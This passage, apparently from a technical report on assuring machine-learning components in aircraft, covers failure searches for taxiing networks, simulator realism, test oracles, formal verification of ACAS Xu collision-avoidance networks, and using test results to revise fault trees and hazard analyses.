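Most of the improvement came from varied images, and adding images of known failures did not reliably help. The version with the best score did better than the two before it near the intersection but worse along most of the runway. Adding intersection images to an already trained network made it worse overall. The search for failures used cross-entropy sampling. After about 1,200 runs, 95% of its samples came from between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, so the search had largely narrowed to one kind of failure.

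Fremont and colleagues state that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype. The 86% success rate is probably optimistic, since the new training images and the final tests used the same runway in the same simulator.

### Small worst-case changes to an image

Shadows and intersections are ordinary features of an airport, but other searches alter an image's pixels directly to find the small change that most worsens the component's performance. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tried this in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, using their own taxiing system, which was similar to TaxiNet. Their system reduced each camera image to 128 greyscale pixels, which a small network converted into a rudder command once a second.

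In 400 ordinary simulations with varied cloud, time of day and starting position, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then used adaptive stress testing to disturb the images. For each image, an analysis tool calculated the pattern of changes that would push the rudder command furthest to one side, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. The search chose the direction and strength of the push, and a run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline.

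With a limit of 2.7% of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8%, it found patterns that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 3.5%, a constant push to the left was too weak, but the search found patterns that turned the aircraft right first and then swung it left, like a pendulum. When the researchers instead used the most damaging of 5,000 random patterns at each step, also at 3.5%, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

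The calculated patterns seem unlikely to occur in flight, because dirt or glare would have to change 128 pixels in the most harmful way, and then do so again a second later for a different image. The search based a disturbance's likelihood only on its largest pixel change, so it treated a calculated pattern as just as likely as harmless speckle of the same strength. The search also did not reliably find the most likely failure. At the 3.5% limit, it found a path with a log-likelihood of −148 when it could use only the strongest disturbances. When it could also use weaker ones, it returned a path with −250, even though the more likely path was still available.

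The disturbances worked best when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes, and they darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges. The weakness this revealed matters in practice because airports have worn edge lines and long gaps in the centreline. Testers could follow up with images of these conditions.

### Weather filters and generated images

Engineers can alter stored images to simulate real conditions such as fog and poor light. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors for a landing system this way. It applies brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths, to 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, which produces 33,180 altered images. The recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stay the same, so a monitor that checks only those values cannot detect the change.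 Such images take little effort to produce, but they give no closed-loop results because the aircraft's path was fixed before the images were altered.

A team that tests a detector in only one difficult condition can badly misjudge how it will perform in others. *AegisBench* (2026) tests systems that look for people from search-and-rescue drones. Three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall (the share of people they find) in simulated rain but lost all of it in low light.

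The way a filter treats distance also matters. *AegisBench* notes that earlier research found that alterations that account for a scene's geometry expose failures that flat filters miss. For example, in fog that leaves 5% of an object's contrast at 100 metres, a sign 85 metres away keeps about 8% of its contrast, while the taxiway 10 metres ahead keeps 74%. A flat filter that reduces contrast across the whole image to 41%, the average of the two, leaves the sign about five times as visible as it should be. The detector could pass that test and still miss the sign in real fog. To judge whether an altered image could occur in flight, testers need to relate the filter's strength to something measurable, such as visibility in metres or the blur of the actual lens.

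Engineers can also train a generative model to produce the camera image for any position of the aircraft. Researchers use such models mainly for proofs over whole regions of input, but can also run simulations with them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) compares a taxiing network's behaviour on generated images and on the simulator images they imitate. The network's estimates had similar errors on both sets of images, and the aircraft followed similar paths from nine starting positions.

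*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes a similar comparison on images held back from training. For each true position, it plots the median of the network's estimates and the range that contains the middle half. This is a sensible check of typical behaviour, but failures are more likely to fall outside that range. A generative model that never produced shadows could still match both well if few of the original images had them.

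### Whether simulated failures occur in flight

Even a good simulator represents the world incompletely. Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, attribute the gap between simulation and reality to incomplete sensor models, unrealistic interactions with the environment and oversimplified dynamics. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, a simulator for precision approaches, argue that plausible-looking images do not establish that a simulation is credible. They review statistical measures of the distance between sets of real and simulated images, and warn that a small overall distance does not show that the simulated set covers the relevant variation. Testing the same system on real and simulated images gives more direct evidence.

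Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing simulators. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated about 110,000 runway images from shared scene descriptions, using two flight simulators and three sources based on satellite imagery. They trained the same type of runway detector on each source and tested each one on all five, at airports not in the training data. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Both taxiing studies relied on X-Plane, so their networks may likewise have learned features of its graphics. Replaying a failure in a second simulator is an easy way to check whether it comes from the scene or from how one simulator draws it.

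In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used real images from cameras on an aircraft. They trained detectors on different mixtures of real daytime images and X-Plane images, then tested them on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images. The scores are average precision out of 100, which rewards finding the runway and marking its position accurately.

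| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, with training to treat real and simulated runways alike | 67.50 | 43.75 |

Detectors trained on the simulated night images did far better at night, so those images had something in common with real ones. But the experiment measured whether training on simulated images carries over to real ones, while a tester needs to know whether a detector's failures on simulated images also occur on real ones. The researchers could have checked this by taking the detector trained on real daytime images, running it on simulated night scenes as well, and comparing its misses with those on real night images.

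Some studies of small drones compare simulation directly with real flight. In *FalconGym* (2025), a quadrotor flying through gates estimated its position with an average error of 26 centimetres in simulation and 27.3 centimetres in reality. These averages are close, but the gates had a radius of only 38 centimetres, so the risk of a crash depends on how often the error is much larger than average.

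*FalconWing* (2025) compares real and simulated landings in a way that would suit larger aircraft. Researchers landed a small fixed-wing drone ten times indoors, then replayed each landing in simulation from the same starting point. They also simulated curved approaches and larger initial offsets, but could not fly these because of limited space and safety limits on the bank angle. This problem would be worse for an airliner, because the failures most useful to reproduce are often too dangerous to fly. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for a full-size aircraft, although Julian and colleagues proposed taxiing a real one to check their simulator.

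Some simulated failures are easy to check without flying. To investigate the errors that shadows caused for TaxiNet in simulation, a team could tow an aircraft along a closed taxiway on a sunny afternoon, record images from its wing camera, and compare the network's estimates with the surveyed position. If the errors recur, the team has confirmed the hazard. If they don't, the team should check whether the sun was at the same angle as in the simulation before concluding that the simulator is wrong.

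### When a search finds nothing

A single realistic failure shows that a hazard exists, whatever method found it. Finding none is much weaker evidence that no hazard exists. Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision from 82 of their 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and they say that either none was reachable or the search missed it.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) shows that finding failures depends heavily on the search algorithm. It tested four algorithms on a set of AI-controlled systems, and each found no failures in at least one system where another algorithm did. One algorithm found failures in 25 of 30 attempts with one controller and in only 1 of 30 with another.

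Engineers can estimate a failure rate only from tests sampled for that purpose. If 4,000 independent random runs produced no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the distribution they had sampled. They could not say this after 4,000 runs of a guided search, where each run depends on earlier ones, unless they used a method such as importance sampling to correct for how the tests were chosen. TaxiNet's 44.8% failure rate came from random runs, but it applies only to the sampled mixture of conditions, in which aircraft often start several metres off the centreline and pointing the wrong way.

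Engineers can measure how good a search is by testing it on a component with a known weakness. They could train a version of the sign detector without any images of snow, confirm that it misses snowy signs, and run the search on it ten times. If only three runs find the weakness, then finding nothing in the real detector is weak evidence that it has no faults, even ones as large as this.

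## Deciding whether an output is correct

Every test needs a test oracle, a rule or source for deciding whether the output is correct. For the landing-gear warning, the requirement is the oracle. The sign detector's specification has no such rule for pixels, so testers must determine the correct output from another source. Each available source is prone to a different kind of error.

### Where verdicts come from

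For camera images, the correct answer usually comes from a person who draws a box around each sign and names its class. Agogino and colleagues define labelled data as correct examples of the function that the model should learn, but annotators overlook some signs. These tend to be hard to see, so the model is likely to miss them too. If both miss a snow-covered sign, the test records no error.

Small annotation errors also matter when a sign is far away. Suppose the model's box must cover at least half of the annotator's box. On a sign 10 pixels wide, a model's box that is 5 pixels too far to the right just passes. The same output would fail if the annotator had drawn the box one pixel further left. On a sign 100 pixels wide, that one-pixel error would change the overlap by only one percentage point.

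For the centreline system, a satellite receiver and a survey of the runway can supply the true position. Glare that misleads the camera doesn't affect the receiver, but instruments tend to have constant errors, such as a delay or an offset. If the receiver's antenna is 10 metres behind the camera and the aircraft points 5 degrees away from the centreline, their positions across the runway differ by 0.87 metres. A tester who doesn't correct for this will wrongly attribute the difference to the network.

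A reference algorithm is available when the network replaces a conventional function, as in collision avoidance. Testers can use it to check millions of outputs with little effort, but any mistake in the reference will be counted as correct.

Testers can also check an output without knowing the right answer by comparing it with the output for a related input, which is called metamorphic testing. If a detector finds a sign in an image, it should still find it when the image is slightly brighter. If a collision-avoidance system advises a left turn, it should advise a right turn in the mirror image of the encounter. A component can satisfy such relations and still be wrong, for example by missing the sign in both images. The relation may also have exceptions. When an intruder approaches from straight ahead, the encounter and its mirror image are identical, so the system may correctly advise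 the same turn in both.

In a closed-loop test, the tester can judge what happened to the aircraft instead of the individual outputs. The aircraft's behaviour is closest to the hazard, but a good outcome can hide bad outputs. If a centreline system's estimate is 2 metres too far left and then 2 metres too far right, the aircraft may hardly move. The controller may also cause a bad outcome, so Fremont and colleagues repeated TaxiNet's failed runs with the controller given the true position.

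### Networks that replace a table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, shows how much a tester can check against a reference algorithm. It advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its original table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied a replacement made of 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

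The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network gives each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

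The obvious test is to compare the networks with the table. Julian and Kochenderfer found 94.9% agreement for VerticalCAS and 97.9% for HorizontalCAS, their companion system that advises turns. These figures don't measure safety, because they count every disagreement equally. Starting a climb advisory one second before the table does is probably harmless, but advising a climb when the table advises a descent, with 15 seconds left, could cause a collision.

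The table isn't exact either. The VerticalCAS table has 65 values of relative altitude between −8,000 and 8,000 feet. Their average spacing is 250 feet, more than twice the 100-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. For an altitude between two of these values, the table uses the nearest one. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes do better because its output varies continuously.

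A network that agreed perfectly with the table could still be unsafe, because it would copy the table's mistakes. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that earlier researchers showed the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

### A verdict on every input in a region

A comparison with the table also covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to decide whether a network satisfies a property at every point in a region. The properties have to be simple enough to write down. One that Katz and colleagues checked, which they call φ₃, is:

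A tester can check a collision-avoidance network's output against a rule about when "clear of conflict" is the wrong advice. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is close, almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. One version of this rule applies when the intruder is 1500 to 1800 feet away (ρ), its bearing is within 0.06 radians of the ownship's heading (θ), and its own heading relative to the ownship's is at least 3.10 radians (ψ). The ownship's speed must also be at least 980 feet per second (v_own) and the intruder's at least 960 (v_int). If "clear of conflict" has the lowest score for any input that meets these conditions, the output is incorrect.

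Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's bearing and ψ is its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second. In words, if a fast intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must advise a turn.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 artificial neurons that apply the function max(0, x), known as a ReLU, so each neuron either passes its input through or outputs zero. For any fixed combination of these two cases, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can find a counterexample or show that none exists. Checking every combination separately would mean solving up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, linear problems.

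Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of this work by letting a neuron's input and output temporarily disagree. Their paper illustrates it with a tiny network that adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x). To find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1, Reluplex proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Set every value to 0. The network's output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
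2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so raise the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so raise the input to 0.5.
4. The neuron's input equals x, so set x to 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

The values now satisfy all the constraints, so Reluplex can stop without considering the neurons' on and off states separately. It splits a neuron into those two cases only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, it often needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

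Later tools rely more on bounds. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes Marabou, a successor to Reluplex with a better search, and ReluVal, which calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. In the tiny network, if x is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, though the true maximum is 1. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0, one neuron always outputs 0 in each half, and the bound drops to 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tighter linear bounds with this kind of splitting and runs on graphics processors.

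Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching (φ₃) | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
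| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the 1 network checked |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable because the property was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can reasonably score badly even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to retrain the network.

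A proved property can also matter less than it appears to. In φ₃, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by roughly 20 feet in that time, far short of the 500 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the network can satisfy φ₃ and they will still collide. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks.

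Verification has become much faster. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the property in the first row. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tools settled many ACAS Xu problems in under three seconds.

Rounding errors remain a problem because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct result. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it. In 2026, the organisers required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly. A counterexample that met the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but the organisers could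 not use it to overrule a proof.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

To show that advisories prevent collisions, a proof has to include the movement of the aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for VerticalCAS in four steps:

1. Divide the range of altitudes, vertical rates and times into 653,600 cells.
2. Use ReluVal to find every advisory that each network might give anywhere in each cell.
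3. Start with all the cells in which the aircraft are 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation. For every possible advisory, calculate which cells they could reach one second later.
4. Repeat until the reachable cells include a near mid-air collision or stop changing.

The calculation includes outcomes that the real system can't produce, because it allows any advisory found in a cell to occur anywhere in that cell. If none of the calculated outcomes is a near mid-air collision, the real system can't produce one either, provided the aircraft behave as assumed.

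VerticalCAS passed for intruders in level flight. The aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The guarantee held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, though the minimum vertical separation fell to 101 feet. The proof failed when the difference was 6 feet per second squared. This failure doesn't show that a collision is possible, because the exaggeration may have caused it.

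When the calculation included a three-second pilot delay, it reached many near mid-air collisions. The network kept reversing its advice because the pilot was still following an older advisory. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the guarantee.

HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, taking 227 hours of processor time compared with less than six for VerticalCAS. With the aircraft flying at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but it failed when the turn-rate limits were widened slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the new ones stayed safe when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second. The researchers could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5% of the distance.

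Teuber and colleagues instead judged a set of VerticalCAS networks by rules that other researchers had already proved safe for any length of time. The rules define which advisories are acceptable in each situation, not which one is best, so a network can disagree with the table and still pass. The team checked whether the networks always obeyed the rules when the intruder flew level, ignoring "clear of conflict" advisories.

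The networks passed for two previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", and failed for the other six. In one failure, the pilot had been told to climb, the network reversed the advice to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. These failures are consistent with the earlier proof because these networks were larger, and Teuber and colleagues examined every state from which a safe manoeuvre was still possible, including those that an encounter starting 40 seconds out might never reach.

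The original ACAS Xu networks did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to them. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed advisories immediately, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They rounded the networks' inputs to make the problem finite. When they found a collision, they replayed it without the rounding.

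Bak and Tran usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its way, but the network turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. They could prove safety only for the rounded version, and only at restricted speeds. For example, the proof worked when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and also when the two aircraft flew at the fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study. Random simulation could easily have missed some of these collisions. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, it found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulations.

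A yes-or-no verdict is hard to use in a fault tree, which needs a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. The bounds still depend on an assumed distribution of inputs.

### Formal methods in the ForMuLA project

ForMuLA, the EASA and Collins Aerospace project mentioned earlier for its data checks, focused mainly on formal methods. According to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), the project matched these methods to EASA's assurance objectives and proposed using them to comply with several of the objectives. The project demonstrated the methods on its bearing-life model.

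Nobody can write down the correct remaining life for every set of sensor readings, so the project checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a reading that indicates wear gets worse, the estimated life must not go up. A verifier can prove this metamorphic relation for a whole region of inputs, while a tester could only try pairs of inputs.

Collins also gave three such networks to the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe robustness problems, in which between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity problems, in which readings shift by 5% to 20%. Both kinds apply only near chosen test points. A third kind requires the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the inputs are within their own given ranges, which can catch an estimate that is stable but badly wrong.

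Cofer also reports a Marabou check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

### What verification cannot yet reach

Verifiers can handle larger networks when the property covers less of the input space. Teuber and colleagues note that tools can check small regions around single inputs for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. The largest network they verified over its full input range had 270 ReLUs. In the 2026 competition, a set of problems covering all states of simple control tasks used networks with only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

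Image networks are far larger. The competition includes one with 138 million parameters, but the problems for it only alter the pixels of chosen images. For object detection, the competition uses a cut-down detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels, and the detector must keep finding the same object when every pixel changes slightly. Stefani and colleagues also describe scaling to deep networks as a common difficulty for formal methods.

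The second difficulty is stating the property, which more computing power would not solve. An engineer can specify "every image within this distance of image 407", but not "every image of a no-entry sign under snow". A proof about image 407 also depends on its label. If an annotator marked the wrong class, the verifier may prove that the network outputs that wrong class for every image within the distance.

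Researchers have tried to describe regions by camera movement, but the movements are tiny. One set of competition problems, based on indoor scenes, allows shifts such as 0.01 mm, a distance an aircraft taxiing at 10 knots covers in about two microseconds.

Another set joins a taxiing controller to a generative model that produces its camera images, so the inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that vary the scene. Engineers can then write properties about positions, but a proof covers only the images that the generative model can produce, which may not include shadows.

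For now, formal verification suits networks with a few numerical inputs. Checking the outputs of camera systems still depends mostly on labels and instruments, and errors in these matter more as the permitted failure rate gets smaller.

### When the verdicts are less reliable than the component

Suppose the sign detector misses one no-entry sign in 10,000, which is half its target rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. In 15,000 encounters, it should miss one or two. Suppose also that in one encounter in a thousand, annotators mislabeled some other sign as a no-entry sign. The detector correctly ignores these 15 signs, but the test counts them as misses. The measured failure rate is then about 16.5 / 15,000, or 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the true rate.

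The team would probably review these failures by hand and correct the labels, but nobody is likely to review the passes, where label errors hide real misses. Suppose a worse detector misses six signs in 15,000 encounters, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the annotators overlooked four of those signs. The measured rate is then 2 / 15,000, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so a detector that misses twice as many signs as allowed appears to meet the target.

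A spot check wouldn't be enough. If reviewers recheck 300 randomly chosen passes and find no mistakes, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the passes are wrong, and 1% is 50 times the target. Taking the labels from a surveyed map of the airport's signs and the aircraft's recorded position would help more. Snow doesn't make the map less accurate, though the map may be out of date.

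Tolerances cause a similar problem when the output is a measurement. Suppose a centreline system is allowed to be wrong by more than 1.5 metres in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of its estimates. The satellite receiver used to measure the true position also has a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The table compares two systems, assuming that all errors are independent and normally distributed around zero.

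| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of its error | 0.30 m | 0.43 m |
| True share of errors over 1.5 m | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Measured share over 1.5 m | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Measured share over 2 m | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

System A easily meets the requirement, but it fails the test at 1.5 metres because the receiver's error adds to the system's own and makes large errors look about 700 times as common. If the team raises the limit to 2 metres to allow for this, system B also passes, although its true rate of large errors is more than twice the permitted rate. A limit of 1.7 metres would separate the two systems correctly, but the team would need to know the receiver's error distribution well to calculate it. With a receiver accurate to 0.05 metres, the team could keep the 1.5-metre limit, and A would pass and B would fail.

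## Using test results to revise the hazard analysis

After ruling out labelling mistakes and receiver errors, a team has to work out what the component's real failures mean for the aircraft. A wrong output might change nothing, or it might show that the aircraft can reach a dangerous state more often than the fault tree predicts. Engineers group the failures by the conditions under which they occurred, trace their effects through the system, and compare the results with the failure conditions they have already listed.

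### Grouping failures by condition

In Issue 2 of its guidance, EASA suggests that applicants look for regions of the ODD where errors are unusually high, then limit the component's use there or change the system's design. Dalla Corte proposes a way to find such regions for components that output a measurement. Before training, engineers divide the ODD into bins, such as night with poor visibility. After training, they calculate the exceedance rate in each bin and mark the worst bins as critical. They freeze the bins once they have chosen the model, then check the critical ones on the test data. The thesis gives example figures for a camera system.

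| Light and visibility | Images | Exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day, over 5 km | 3,333 | 0.3% |
| Night, over 5 km | 2,500 | 0.8% |
| Dusk, 1 to 5 km | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| Night, 1 to 5 km | 200 | 2.5% |
| Dusk, under 1 km | 155 | 3.1% |
| Night, under 1 km | 96 | 4.8% |

The rate over all 7,284 images is 0.8%, a sixth of the rate in the worst bin. If wrong outputs could have major effects, Dalla Corte would allow an overall rate of 5%, minus a margin for generalisation error, and 7.5% in a critical bin. When a critical bin fails, the developers have to remove that bin's conditions from the ODD or go back to training.

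Every bin in the table passes, but the last one contains only 96 images. If five of them are failures, the true rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Dalla Corte adds no statistical margin to the bin limits, partly because collecting more images of a rare condition would make the dataset less representative. A team that keeps its difficult cases in a separate pool can add a thousand images of misty nights without this problem.

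Binned results can show only the effects of the conditions used to define the bins. TaxiNet's shadow errors occurred on clear afternoons, so they would have been in the best bin in this table. Engineers should therefore also compare the failures within each bin, looking for a shared time, place or image feature.

### From a wrong output to its effect on the aircraft

The rest of the system may prevent a wrong output from causing harm. To check, engineers can feed the recorded errors into a closed-loop simulation and vary their size and duration until the aircraft crosses a safety limit. A 1-metre error in the centreline estimate that lasts the whole landing may be harmful even if a 3-metre error that lasts a tenth of a second is not.

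The severity of a failure's effect depends on what the aircraft is doing at the time. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén) assesses a hypothetical landing aid that finds runway lights and markings in fog. The pilot may continue below a set decision height only after identifying certain lights or markings. If the aid has found none by then, the pilot abandons the landing, and the effect is minor. Losing them below that height is major, and losing them below 100 feet is hazardous, because the pilot must still abandon the landing but has less height to spare. If the aid matches something it has detected to the wrong light or marking, the effect is catastrophic because the pilot can't tell that the match is wrong.

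A failed test of this aid at 80 feet therefore counts against an objective of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, while the same failure well above the decision height counts against 10⁻³. The severity of a failure can't be determined from the test record unless it includes the height as well as the image and the result.

Engineers can then update the fault tree. In the earlier example, the sign detector misses half of the snowy signs it encounters on a wet surface at dusk, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ misses per flight. Suppose all other misses add 1 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and the hardware figures from the simplified tree are unchanged.

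```
No alert at a no-entry sign              9 × 10⁻⁴ per flight
└─ OR
   ├─ detector misses snowy sign at dusk 5 × 10⁻⁴
   ├─ detector misses another sign       1 × 10⁻⁴
   ├─ controller hardware fails          2 × 10⁻⁴
   └─ warning system hardware fails      1 × 10⁻⁴
```

Sign detection now exceeds its budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴, but the total for the whole tree is still well below the 4 × 10⁻³ that the objective allows for a four-hour flight. The team could fix the detector or give it a larger share of the budget. Changing the budget would take less work, but the team should first check how often snow affects signs at individual airports. At a northern airport where one sign in 50 meets these conditions in winter, the detector would miss a sign on one flight in 50, which is five times the rate the objective allows.

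### A new cause or a new failure condition

A failure condition describes a state of the aircraft or system, so engineers need to check whether the test led to a state already on their list. The flight phase, the crew's awareness and the severity should match too. If they all match, the test has found a new cause of a known failure condition. The snowy signs, for example, are a new cause of a missing alert. Engineers then keep the same severity and objective and add a branch to the fault tree.

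Suppose the braking version of the sign detector mistakes a red board for a no-entry sign and stops the aircraft on an active runway. If the list of failure conditions covers unnecessary braking only on taxiways, this is a new failure condition. It needs its own severity, objective and fault tree because another aircraft may be about to land on that runway.

Splitting one failure condition into several by cause would be a mistake. If a team listed incorrect steering at night, in rain and in eight other situations as ten separate failure conditions, each with an objective of 10⁻⁹, it would allow ten times as much incorrect steering as the rules do.

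Some findings change an existing entry in the hazard analysis. For example, a failure to alert the crew to a sign is classified as minor because the crew is also looking out for signs. If simulator tests showed that crews look out less when they have the system, the team would have to reconsider that classification.

### The runway-alignment study

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown, for example when the pilot is incapacitated. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which has an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, as TaxiNet does. A flight management system combines the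 three units' estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The GE engineers list failure conditions at three levels. They classify those in the first two rows below as catastrophic, whether or not a pilot can override the system.

| Level | Wrong guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | Loss of lateral steering |
| Three units combined | Hazardously misleading corrections | No corrections from any unit |
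| Network | Poor robustness: wrong estimates on images with common noise or distortion that the training data lacked | Out-of-distribution input: the filter rejects the image, so the network gives no estimate |

The engineers also assess each condition in every flight phase and add an entry when the severity differs. All their system-level entries concern landing, which they define as ending when the pilot applies power to take off again. If a test showed the system still steering after that, they would need a new entry.

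The last row lists out-of-distribution input under "no guidance", which is right only if the filter works. If the filter misses an unfamiliar image, the network may produce a wrong estimate, which is why Dalla Corte classes such inputs as a cause of misleading output. The fault tree needs a branch for no guidance and another for misleading output, and the filter's miss rate determines how the failures divide between them.

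The engineers address poor robustness by requiring the training data to include all known variations that can affect the network's output, except deliberate attacks. A reviewer can check that the data include rain, but that doesn't show that the network works well in rain. The study's test results show the same problem with darkness.

### What an average loss hides

The study uses public images from the X-Plane simulator, taken from the right wing of a small aircraft on one runway. It has about 6,600 test images for each of four lighting conditions. The engineers compare a network trained on all four conditions with networks each trained on only one. They report each network's loss, which combines the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

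| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all four conditions has an average loss of 6.4, which doesn't describe its performance in any of them. Night images make up a quarter of the test set but cause 62% of the total loss. If only 5% of the images had been taken at night, the average would have been 3.9, about the same as the network's loss in the afternoon.

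Even the night figure is an average. To simplify, this example treats all the error as position error, measured in metres. A loss of 15.7 could mean that every estimate is about 4 metres off, or that 99 estimates in 100 are as accurate as the daytime ones and the other is 35 metres off. A single bad estimate might have no effect on the controller, but the controller would follow a steady 4-metre error. The team therefore has to examine the individual errors and the order in which they occurred.

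More night images of the same kind may not help much. The network trained only on night images had about 45,000 of them and still did worse at night than the network trained on all the images. The processing before the network may be part of the reason. It reduces each picture to 128 brightness values, using only the brightest pixels in each area, and at night those pixels may show the runway lights but not the painted lines.

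### From the table to a revised hazard entry

The GE engineers don't use these results to revise their hazard analysis. The example below uses invented figures to show how a team could do so.

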